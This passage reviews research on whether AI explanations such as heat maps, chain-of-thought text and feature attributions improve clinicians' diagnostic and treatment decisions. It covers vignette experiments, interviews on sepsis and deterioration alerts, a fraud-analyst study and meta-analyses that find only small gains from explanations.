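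Spitzer and colleagues examined this possibility by looking only at cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. The percentages they report are consistent with there being eight such cases. On these, accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the diagnosis only, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the chain of thought. The chain of thought had no significant advantage, and the list, which had looked like the worst format, scored slightly higher. The researchers rightly point out that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the AI's help made the most difference. Eight cases are also too few to rule out a modest benefit.

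They also analyzed all 20 cases statistically, accounting for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, and the chain of thought kept a significant advantage over both other formats. This is the best evidence for their conclusion, but the radiologists in each group all read the same 20 texts. GPT-4 was running at a setting that makes its output vary from one run to the next, so a format could do well because a few of its texts happened to be good. Researchers would need many cases or several texts per case to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the particular texts.

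The next table shows how often the radiologists followed the advice, which is more revealing. It gives the share of their diagnoses that matched GPT-4's. When GPT-4 gave a list, only the first diagnosis on it counted as a match.

| GPT-4's output | Diagnosis only | List of five | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
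| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the chain of thought followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time, compared with 25.0% and 30.6% in the two groups that saw no reasoning. This suggests that they didn't use the reasoning to catch mistakes. They accepted 94.0% of correct diagnoses when the reasoning was wrong, slightly more than when it was right. They may have recognised the disease in the image and paid little attention to the text.

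The list of five stands out because radiologists often accepted its first entry when that entry was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of other diagnoses. That can't fully explain the result, because the right diagnosis was second on the list in three of the seven cases where the first entry was wrong. The formats also gave wrong diagnoses in different numbers of cases, and some wrong diagnoses are more plausible than others.

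The three groups of radiologists rated the AI as similarly helpful, so their ratings alone would not have revealed any difference between the formats. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups. As in several experiments with laypeople, someone who copied every answer would have done better than people who used their judgement. The study used a February 2024 version of GPT-4, which was already far behind the best models when the radiologists saw its output. When a model makes fewer mistakes, spotting them matters less, and the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

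### Ten clinicians, one explanation

An explanation can help some clinicians and hinder others, which averages can hide. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tracked participants individually and could see these differences. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. They judged 65 images without AI, then with a model's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation. The example-based explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of training images, along with the ages of the fetuses in them.

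The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 with both the estimate and an explanation. The drop from 15.7 to 14.3 was not statistically significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better to copy its estimate. Their weight of advice was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

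With explanations, six participants improved and four got worse. The average error fell by 7.1 days for two participants and rose by 4.6 days for another. One of the two who improved most wrote that seeing which area the model used had increased their trust and understanding. Another participant stopped revealing the model's predictions because the explanations seemed so unhelpful. The explanations did harm by leading this clinician to ignore a model that was better at the task, and the clinician's error rose by 4.4 days. When participants saw explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as overreliance, although overreliance is the problem designers tend to worry about.

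Nicolson and colleagues found that a participant's age, experience, opinion of AI and other information known beforehand did not predict who would benefit. The change in error did correlate with participants' agreement, afterwards, that the explanations had been helpful (r = −0.74, so those who agreed more tended to improve more). This is one of the few cases where ratings matched a real benefit, but it may be due to chance in a group of ten, and it helps little with deciding in advance who should get explanations.

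The task was also unusual, because sonographers normally work out a fetus's age by measuring the head and consulting a growth chart, and nobody is trained to do it by eye. Several participants could not relate the highlighted regions to anything they would use themselves. One said that the naked eye cannot analyse such an area "but maybe the algorithm can". Participants' average comfort with the idea of using machine learning for this purpose in their own practice fell from 4.3 out of 5 before the study to 3.5 after it.

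### How much the explanation adds

Four of these experiments measured how much the AI's output alone changed accuracy, and how much adding an explanation changed it further. The table gives these changes in percentage points.

| Experiment | Explanation | Effect of the output alone | Further effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, sound model | Heat map | +2.9 | +1.5 |
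| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | Heat map | −11.3 | +2.3 (not significant) |
| Neurosurgeons | Heat map | +5.2 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | Named and outlined features | +6.1 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Chain of thought | +5.0 (not significant) | +7.2 |

The explanation adds more than the output only in the last row, where the model's diagnoses also improved. Based on the other rows, a hospital that could afford either a better model or better explanations would have good reason to choose the model. Many medical studies cannot be included in a table like this because they lack an AI-only condition. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, for example, 20 physicians predicted whether treatment would control patients' lung cancer. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65% when they received a model's prediction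 together with a feature attribution.

The table does not show that one type of explanation is better than another, because the experiments also differed in the clinicians, the task and the quality of the AI. In the experiments with weaker results, clinicians had to work out a missing step themselves. A heat map of a brain scan or a patch of fetal skull shows where to look but not why. The annotated X-rays and the single named skin feature in the 2025 experiment showed clinicians what to look for. Accuracy rose in both experiments, but one used only correct advice and the other had no comparison group.

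Studies seem to disagree about how expertise affects the benefit of explanations. Gaube and colleagues found a clear benefit only for non-radiologists. But in Chanda and colleagues' 2024 experiment, clinicians with more experience examining magnified skin images gained slightly more from explanations, and accuracy fell most in the group that rarely used the technique. The 2025 experiment found no link with years of experience, and Spitzer and colleagues found broadly similar results for more and less experienced radiologists.

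One way to reconcile these findings is to suppose that an explanation helps clinicians who understand it and did not already know what it says. An arrow pointing at a shadow on an X-ray shows an emergency doctor something that a radiologist would probably have found anyway. A phrase like "pseudopods at the lesion margin" means a lot to someone who examines moles every week but very little to others. Years in the profession are a poor measure of this understanding or prior knowledge. No experiment has tested this account directly, and all the differences by expertise are small enough to be partly due to chance.

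### When the advice is wrong

None of these experiments clearly shows that explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice. Heat maps recovered at most a small part of the accuracy lost to biased models, and radiologists did not reject more wrong diagnoses when they saw a chain of thought than when they saw only the diagnosis. In Chanda and colleagues' 2024 experiment, clinicians agreed with 63.0% of the network's wrong diagnoses without an explanation and 67.9% with one. The margin of error for this difference runs from a decrease of about 1 percentage point to an increase of 11, so the explanations could have been harmful and are unlikely to have helped much. In the eye-tracking experiment, explanations did not lead dermatologists to inspect an image significantly more when the AI was wrong.

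Results on prescribing are similar. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, found that explanations did not significantly increase how closely clinicians followed an AI's suggestion. They also cite an earlier study of psychiatric medication in which explanations did not protect users from deliberately poor recommendations. Some participants in the 2023 study objected that the factors in the explanation did not seem physiologically plausible. Such an objection is hard to act on because the list of factors looks the same whether the model has picked up something irrelevant, like ink on a patient's skin, or found a real pattern that doctors don't know about.

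If clinicians mostly ignore the content of explanations, they should respond to a false one much as they do to a true one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a way to test this. In ten cases, clinicians chose an insulin dose on their own, then after seeing the AI's recommended dose, and then after also seeing an explanation. The explanation was a feature attribution, which shows how much each factor contributed to the recommendation, but the researchers had matched each contribution to the wrong factor. Experts removed any combination that might describe a rare but real patient, and nobody told the clinicians that anything was wrong.

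The scrambled explanations, like the placebic ones in the chess experiment, let researchers test whether the content matters. The insulin study's main score combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, which is a weakness because confidence can rise without any improvement in the dose. Researchers who adopt the design should report accuracy and confidence separately.

### What vignettes leave out

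Vignettes are useful because researchers know the correct diagnosis, can show hundreds of clinicians the same patient, and can make the AI wrong on purpose, which would be unethical with a real patient. Jabbour and colleagues, for example, used vignettes to show doctors a pneumonia score that depended on age.

But the mix of patients in vignettes usually differs from the mix in a clinic. Half of the lesions in the eye-tracking experiment were melanomas, and Chanda and colleagues warn that the results may not hold where most lesions are clearly harmless. Suppose that 1,000 people have a mole checked and 20 of them have melanoma. Suppose also that dermatologists who see only the AI's diagnosis recognise 80% of melanomas and 80% of harmless moles, which gives a balanced accuracy of 80%. The table shows two ways an explanation could raise balanced accuracy to 82.5%, assuming that dermatologists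 remove every mole they take for a melanoma.

| | Melanomas recognised | Harmless moles recognised | Melanomas missed | Harmless moles removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's diagnosis alone | 80% | 80% | 4 | 196 |
| Explanation makes doctors more cautious | 90% | 75% | 2 | 245 |
| Explanation makes doctors less cautious | 75% | 90% | 5 | 98 |

Reporting only the gain of 2.5 points hides the difference between these two explanations. With one, clinicians find two more cancers but 49 more people have an operation. With the other, they miss one more cancer but spare 98 people an operation. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess the harm that wrong decisions could cause. A misdiagnosis in a vignette also has no consequences for anyone, so participants may be less careful than they would be with a patient, although knowing that researchers are watching may make them more careful.

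Most of these experiments also test clinicians who are using the display for the first time. None of the sonographers had used heat maps to analyse images before, and they had written instructions and a video to learn from. Someone who works with the same display for a year might learn which of its signals to take seriously, or might soon stop reading it. Clinicians also learn over time how often a particular model is wrong and for which patients, which they can hardly learn in a session of 16 or 20 cases.

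The participants are not a random sample of clinicians either. Those in the Michigan experiment were younger than average, and 42 of the 156 radiologists who agreed to take part in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment did not finish. People who complete a long online survey about AI may be unusually interested in the subject or unusually patient. Participants also had as much time as they wanted for each case, and the explanation was already on the screen. At work, a radiologist with forty scans waiting may have to click to open the explanation, and no vignette study can show how often radiologists would do so.

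## Interviews with clinicians and observation at work

To learn when clinicians want an explanation and how they use it, researchers interview them, ask them to think aloud as they review a patient's record, or study software already used in hospitals. What clinicians say they need often differs from how they use explanations, and interviews alone are good evidence only of what they say.

### What clinicians say they need

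Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that would warn doctors when a patient with heart failure is about to get worse. All 15 saw the same patient case and prediction, with three explanations: a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals, and a rule about two blood values. Twelve ranked the bar chart first. They liked being able to read it at a glance, and many said it matched their own view of the case.

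Seven participants were unsure about something in the bar chart, such as what a SHAP value is, until the interviewer explained it, so the ranking does not show that people understand bar charts without help. Six misunderstood the counterfactual table, typically by reading its three separate scenarios as one patient's values over time.

Some participants thought the counterfactuals could suggest a treatment, and others saw a danger in that. The table indicated that the patient's risk score would be lower with more haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. One cardiologist worried that a colleague might wrongly order a transfusion because of this.

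Staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina also wanted explanations they could act on. For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) had 16 of them, from physicians to case managers, think aloud while reviewing a mock-up, then interviewed them. The mock-up showed three patients' risk that their HIV would no longer be controlled. One participant said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transportation, they would address that first. Another wanted to see how much homelessness contributed to the risk, so that a social worker could look for housing.

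The explanations in the mock-up could not support that use. LIME produced them from a model trained on ordinary health records. If the display attributes 15 percentage points of a 67% risk to homelessness, finding the patient a home would not necessarily lower the risk to 52%, because homelessness may partly stand in for other problems that the records don't capture.

### When clinicians want a reason

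One clinician in the HIV study said they would probably not open an explanation if the program's assessment matched their own, but might if the program rated a patient as higher risk than they did. Wu and colleagues conclude that demand for explanations depends on the situation, although the clearest evidence they quote is from this one clinician. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that clinicians interviewed by Hassan and colleagues also considered explanations especially important when they disagreed with the AI.

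Opening explanations only after a disagreement is a sensible way for doctors to save time, but it means they will never see one when they and the program make the same mistake. When they do disagree, the explanation helps only if it shows which of them is right, and the vignette experiments give little reason to expect that.

Clinicians in a Norwegian project wanted less explanation than the developers had expected. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues spent 18 months following a team whose software estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The team tried several explanation methods, but none satisfied the clinicians. When three clinicians eventually tested the software on nine infants, a simple graph of the prediction was enough for them because they could compare it with their own assessment.

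The team was allowed to show clinicians the prediction only after they had decided on treatment, so the clinicians always had their own assessment first. People who see a prediction first may need more help to question it. Buçinca and colleagues found that asking people to decide before seeing advice was one of the designs that reduced overreliance, so the order in which clinicians decided and saw the prediction may have mattered as much as the graph.

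### Two explanations of one alert

Two methods can give different explanations of the same prediction even if neither is wrong. Researchers call such differences the disagreement problem. Suppose a program adds 0.40 to a patient's score for oxygen below 90% and 0.15 for a pulse above 115. The patient has an oxygen level of 80% and a pulse of 116. A method that replaces each value with a normal one attributes 0.40 to oxygen and 0.15 to the pulse. Another method makes small changes to each value. Raising oxygen to 82% makes no difference, while lowering the pulse to 114 takes 0.15 off the score, so this method lists the pulse and leaves out oxygen.

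In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed conflicts of this kind to seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. In interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, they looked at a prototype that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but the second method's three factors did not include it. For another patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The alert was correct for both patients.

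Twelve of the 14 participants said that an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and should be weighed with everything else they know. Most did not try to work out which explanation was right. One senior doctor pointed out that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion, and a senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was "not that great". Some participants did choose between explanations. One doctor preferred the method that fitted their existing beliefs, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

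Checking the patient is a good response because it can show whether the patient is getting worse, though not which explanation is faithful. That may not matter much when the alert is correct, but the study did not include false alarms, where one of two conflicting explanations might happen to be convincing. The participants also described what they would do, and nobody observed them doing it on a ward.

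### Thinking aloud over a patient's record

Explanations sometimes draw attention to information that clinicians have missed. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025), five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for a Danish online clinic thought aloud while using a program that predicts which of four treatments suits a patient. One invented patient had low scores on every questionnaire but reported having a phobia. Several psychologists, including one who said "Oh, didn't see that," noticed the phobia only when the explanation listed it as the main reason for the prediction.

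This resembles the experiment with annotated X-rays, where the marks showed physicians where to look. However, one psychologist noticed the phobia from the prediction alone, and nobody used the program without explanations, so we can't tell from the study how much the explanations added. The psychologists trusted the program less when an explanation included a personal detail with no apparent causal link to the prediction. They were willing to let it send clear cases on to an interview, but not reject anyone.

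In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, ten participants used a program that predicts whether lung cancer will return and explains its score with examples of other patients. Seven said the examples confused or misled them, and only three understood the approach.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman et al., 2023) provides the most detailed record of what clinicians do with AI advice that comes with an explanation. Twenty-four intensive care clinicians from one American hospital system treated four patients on screen while thinking aloud. The patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI recommended doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each clinician treated the first patient without AI and the second with only a recommendation. For the third patient they also saw a feature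 attribution, and for the fourth a chart comparing five possible treatments.

On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful when it came with the attribution than when it came without an explanation, and they said the attribution version did more for their confidence. These higher ratings may partly reflect growing familiarity with the program, because everyone saw the versions in the same order. But clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time with either version, compared with 33% when they saw no AI. Nagendran and colleagues found much the same in their prescribing experiment.

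The recordings show why the averages moved so little. Seven clinicians never let the AI affect their decision. Three followed it completely when they were unsure and ignored it otherwise, and two always accepted at least part of its advice. The other 12 negotiated, taking some parts of a recommendation and leaving others. In 14 of their 36 decisions with AI, they agreed with it about either fluids or vasopressors but not both. Others accepted the plan but changed the dose or timing. One clinician, for example, would give fluids first and add a vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond.

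Explanations affected some of these negotiations. One clinician wanted to restart vasopressors, saw on the chart of alternatives that few colleagues had done so for similar patients, and gave fluids instead. Another rejected a recommendation because they could not see why low blood urea nitrogen was a reason to give fluids. The program sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a treatment for each group. The attribution covered only why this patient belonged to a particular group, so it could not have explained why the program recommended fluids.

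Most experiments would miss this behaviour because they record only whether a person follows advice. They would count a doctor who follows the advice on fluids but not on the vasopressor as disagreeing, even though the advice changed the treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues deliberately chose moments when the AI departed from common practice, and nobody knows which treatment would have been best, so it is unclear whether the change was an improvement.

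In the sepsis study, seniority did not seem to predict how clinicians used the AI, and the two who always accepted part of its advice were both senior physicians. This is a reason to doubt the view of some of the Australian participants, who expected junior staff to need explanations most and senior staff to rely on their own judgement.

### Sepsis alerts in daily use

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at an American community hospital who had used a sepsis alert called TREWS for at least six months. The alert page listed the measurements behind each alert and starred the most important ones. The software chose which to star by replacing each value with the population average and calculating how much the predicted risk changed.

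Clinicians had little time to explore the stars. None fully understood how the program worked, and some wrongly thought it checked each measurement against a fixed limit. They did not think understanding the logic of a particular alert would change their decisions. They trusted the program because they had seen how it behaved with different patients, colleagues recommended it, and they knew how its developers had tested it. The developers had also designed it to sound an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, so clinicians could usually confirm the problem at the bedside.

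Records from five hospitals over two years show that clinicians entered an assessment for 89% of the program's 31,591 alerts, while users of most such systems respond to between 6% and 45%. The clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed. These figures don't measure how often clinicians looked at the stars. They show that clinicians can adopt a program widely without studying its explanations, but they don't rule out that the stars made a difference, since the page always included them.

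At some hospitals, the doctor may not see the program's display. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports interviews with emergency physicians and nurses who used another alert, Sepsis Watch. Its designers had replaced a numerical risk score with three coloured categories to make it easier to understand. Nurses monitored the display and passed their own assessment to the physicians. A physician who asks why a patient is on the list therefore gets the answer from a nurse, who can also describe the patient.

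None of these studies reports how often anyone opened or read an explanation. Software could record this automatically, which would let researchers check whether clinicians really look for explanations when they disagree with a program, though not whether reading them leads to better decisions.

### Fraud analysts at their usual task

A study outside medicine did compare decisions with and without explanations among people doing their usual work. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, recruited three professional fraud analysts. They reviewed past purchases from an online shop whose program had found them neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. As in their normal work, they could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. The researchers measured the cost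 of mistakes as

share of revenue lost = 1 − (revenue realised / revenue possible with perfect decisions)

The analysts reviewed 500 purchases in each condition. The times in the table include a penalty for each purchase they passed on. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter are feature attribution methods, like LIME.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per purchase | Sure of their decision |
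|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 12% |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 24% |
| Score explained by TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 27% |
| Score explained by TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 33% |
| Score explained by LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 36% |

The risk score saved the analysts a lot of time, but less when it came with explanations. The explanations made the analysts more confident without reducing the cost of their mistakes. In interviews afterwards, the analysts said the explanations had helped them see which details to focus on, but the explanations did not make them faster or better at the task.

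Amarasinghe and colleagues also showed the analysts explanations that listed random or irrelevant factors, such as the last two digits of an internet address. The analysts rated these much worse than the real explanations, but their decisions were about as good with either, so the real explanations had not improved their work.

Only three analysts took part, and they went through the conditions in sequence, starting with the purchase details alone. Practice may therefore account for some of the time the score seemed to save, but it doesn't easily explain why the analysts slowed down again when the explanations appeared.

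In an earlier experiment with the same analysts, explanations restored much of the accuracy the analysts lost when they saw the score. But half of the purchases in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with about 15% in reality, and every mistake counted equally, whatever it cost the shop. The benefit disappeared in the later experiment, whose design was closer to the analysts' real work.

### No trial in live care

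No published trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to receive explanations while treating real patients, or to have measured whether explanations improve patients' health. Adams and colleagues' 2022 study of patient outcomes after hospitals introduced TREWS can't isolate the effect of the stars, because the hospitals introduced them together with the alert. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a June 2026 review of AI for sepsis in intensive care, counted 64 studies that used explanation methods, few of which connected the explanations to what clinicians did. In September 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* still called for studies that compare a prediction alone with a prediction and its explanation.

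Regulation is one obstacle to early testing. Haas and colleagues point out that developers in Europe generally need to certify a program as a medical device before they can test it in live care, but certification requires evidence that the program is transparent. The Norwegian team could test its software early because it did so as research and showed predictions only after the treatment decision. As a result, the test could not reveal any effect on care.

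A hospital that already uses an approved alert would have an easier option. It could show the starred measurements on randomly chosen wards, hide them on the others, and compare how often clinicians dismissed true alerts and acted on false ones.

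## The pooled results, and competing accounts of when explanations help

A trial on hospital wards would measure the effect of one explanation of one alert. Researchers estimate the effect of explanations in general using meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

### What a gain of 0.09 means

Experiments score people in different ways, so a meta-analysis first converts each result into a common unit, the standardised mean difference (SMD):

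SMD = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of people's scores

The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. Suppose people who see only an AI's answers get 70% of cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If people who also see explanations average 75%, the SMD is 5/10, or 0.5.

Haag's 2026 meta-analysis covers 33 experiments from 27 articles, all on tasks where each decision is either right or wrong. People who received AI advice with explanations outscored people who had no help by 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76) and people who saw only the AI's output by 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). In the example above, these differences would be 5.2 and 0.9 percentage points, so most of the benefit comes from the AI's answer.

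The SMD can also be turned into a probability. If scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the chance that a random person with explanations outscores a random person without them is

Φ(SMD / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an SMD of 0.09 the chance is 52.5%, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference. For 0.52 it is 64%.

A single experiment can easily miss an effect as small as 0.09. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 1,900 people in each of two groups, and the largest experiment with clinicians described earlier had 457 people altogether. Testing the same people with and without explanations takes fewer participants, but Haag left out those experiments because people may improve with practice. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and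 colleagues, 2022) covered only nine articles and found no effect of explanations beyond that of the AI's predictions. Haag describes this earlier estimate as similarly small, so the newer result is probably statistically significant because it draws on more data rather than because explanations have improved.

Even the pooled gain of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias by checking, for example, how the researchers assigned people to groups and whether they might have reported results selectively. The gain from explanations was 0.05 in experiments at low risk (−0.04 to 0.14), 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those at high risk (0.11 to 0.45). Only four of the 33 experiments were at high risk, but without them the pooled gain falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant (−0.01 to 0.15). Explanations may still have a small average benefit,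 but a large one is implausible.

No type of explanation clearly did better than the others. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the gain for attributions differs significantly from zero, but the other two estimates are so imprecise that the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't settle whether clinicians should get attributions, as Brankovic and colleagues suggest, or counterfactuals, as Dhar and colleagues recommend.

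The experiments also agreed with one another fairly well. About half of the variation in their results was beyond what chance would explain, but most of that came from five unusual results. Without those five, the average was 0.10 and the share beyond chance fell to 15%. This agreement is less informative if most of the experiments used similar tasks and explanations, because they may not have tested a kind of explanation that works well.

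### Why counting positive studies looks better

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* seems much more encouraging. It covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI output on medical images. Of the 34 that explicitly measured the effect on decisions, 23 reported an improvement. Of the 33 that measured trust or confidence, 24 reported an increase.

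The results differ partly because the studies compared different things. For example, the review counts the neurosurgeons' experiment as positive, although the AI's prediction alone produced 5.2 of the 6 points they gained. Haag's figure of 0.09 excludes the gain from the prediction alone.

Counting positive studies also leaves out how large the effect is and how many people took part. Suppose the true effect of explanations is 0.09 and every experiment compares two groups of 20 people. About 61% of the experiments would find a higher average with explanations, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. With 1,000 people in each group, about 98% would. The same tiny effect can therefore make slightly more than half of studies positive or nearly all of them, depending on their size. Of the 51 studies in the imaging review, 33 had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated only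 eight at low risk of bias.

In one of those eight, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations, which did not change their trust but made their diagnoses less accurate. In another, 45 emergency physicians saw an AI's predictions and heat maps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19 in their normal work, and their diagnoses did not change. Several of the favourable results at low risk of bias were ratings of how clear or useful the explanations seemed.

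Increased trust may lead clinicians to accept mistakes, so it isn't a benefit in itself. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians safer, for instance by including wrong predictions on purpose. Two reported a benefit, two reported harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

The reviewers conclude that example-based explanations, which they take to include counterfactuals, and explanations that use medical concepts are more promising than heat maps. Their main evidence for examples is an experiment with 118 participants, in which counterfactuals led to better understanding, trust and satisfaction than two attribution methods. But the participants were not experts, and there is no sign in Haag's estimates that examples or counterfactuals improve decisions more than attributions do. The idea is not established, but it is worth testing on clinicians' decisions.

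Romy Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heat maps to see when they helped. They helped more often when people had to judge the AI, for example by predicting its output, than when they had to judge the image. In tasks about the image, heat maps usually helped only when the AI was right. One would expect this pattern if heat maps make people follow the AI more often without helping them spot its mistakes. The choice of heat map method made surprisingly little difference.

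### How much of the research involves people

These reviews rest on a small part of the literature. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had terms such as "human evaluation" or "user test" in the title or abstract, and 128 of the 253, or 0.7% of all the papers, reported an evaluation with people.

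The true share must be higher, because Suh and colleagues read only those 253 papers and their search terms did not include "user study". Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 papers with user studies, almost five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' sample from three leading conferences, 11% of papers had user studies. But Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten evaluations, the share would still be only 7%. They also found that 46% of the papers on explanation methods that used their search terms had not tested the explanations on people.

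The quality of the user studies may matter more than their number. Pičulin and colleagues found that most studies have no baseline or placebo explanations for comparison, and that the participants and tasks often differ from those in real use. Haag rejected 82 reports for lack of a suitable control group, three times as many as the meta-analysis included.

### Whether people can check the answer

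An average close to zero could mean that explanations hardly ever matter, or that they help only in conditions that most experiments fail to create. Researchers have proposed several such conditions.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. Its best example is a maze. If an AI says only that the maze has a way out, the user must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the user can check whether the path crosses a wall.

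The benefit of such an explanation can be large. Suppose people can tell for certain whether the AI is right, accept its answer when it is, and otherwise decide alone. Then

accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h

where a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. In Fok and Weld's example, someone who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Their joint accuracy is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%, so even a very bad AI helps a little. If the AI were also right 80% of the time, and its mistakes were no harder for people than other cases, joint accuracy would be 96%.

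Most explanations in medicine don't allow this kind of check. A doctor who reads "alarm because of low oxygen" can confirm that the oxygen was low, but not that the patient has pneumonia, because heart failure also lowers oxygen. The marked cells in a Ki-67 count are more like the path through the maze, because a pathologist can look at each one.

Fok and Weld list 29 published results and check each for complementary performance, meaning that people given AI advice with explanations did better than both the people alone and the AI alone. All five results where they considered the explanation checkable showed complementary performance. Of the other 24 results, 21 did not. The remaining three did, but people did as well with just the AI's answers and confidence scores.

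The split is impressive, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable after the results were known. All five successes also involved mazes or questions with definite answers, so the type of task could explain the pattern as well as checkability does. One of the failures, the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, could not have shown a gain because nobody knew the best treatment.

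Fok and Weld also make a testable prediction. Suppose people must say which of three exits from a maze is nearest. Drawing the path to the exit the AI chose should not help, because another exit might be nearer. It should help to draw the shortest path to each exit. A medical study could compare an explanation that supports one diagnosis with one that also shows why the alternatives don't fit, using cases where a later test settled the diagnosis.

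On this account, whether an explanation is faithful hardly matters for a single decision. An AI could reach an answer one way and justify it another, and the justification would still help if the reader could check it. This is plausible for a proof or a quotation from a record, but not for heat maps, because their value depends on whether they show what influenced the model.

### Whether checking is worth the effort

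An explanation can be checkable in principle but take too long to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a right answer. Someone with AI advice can decide alone, check the AI's work, or accept the answer. Accepting takes the least effort, so an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than deciding alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that many earlier experiments found no benefit because checking their explanations took about as much effort as doing the task.

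They tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of a maze's four exits was the real one, with advice from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small mazes (10 by 10 squares), the drawn path did not change how often people accepted wrong answers, presumably because they could solve the maze themselves. In large ones (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance. Written directions such as "left, left, up" contained the same information but did not reduce overreliance. When the software coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

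People also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. If an AI is wrong a fifth of the time, catching all its mistakes is worth an average of 10 cents a maze at the higher rate but only 0.2 cents at the lower one, which is hardly worth a few seconds' work.

This is the best tested of the accounts, because Vasconcelos and colleagues registered most of their predictions before collecting data. Two predictions in the first study failed. The drawn path did not reduce overreliance in medium-sized mazes, and the researchers found no evidence that its effect in large mazes depended on how much a person enjoys demanding mental work. The bigger limitation is that every wrong answer in their mazes came with a visible mistake. A written argument for the wrong diagnosis may contain nothing that a doctor could spot as easily as a line through a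 wall.

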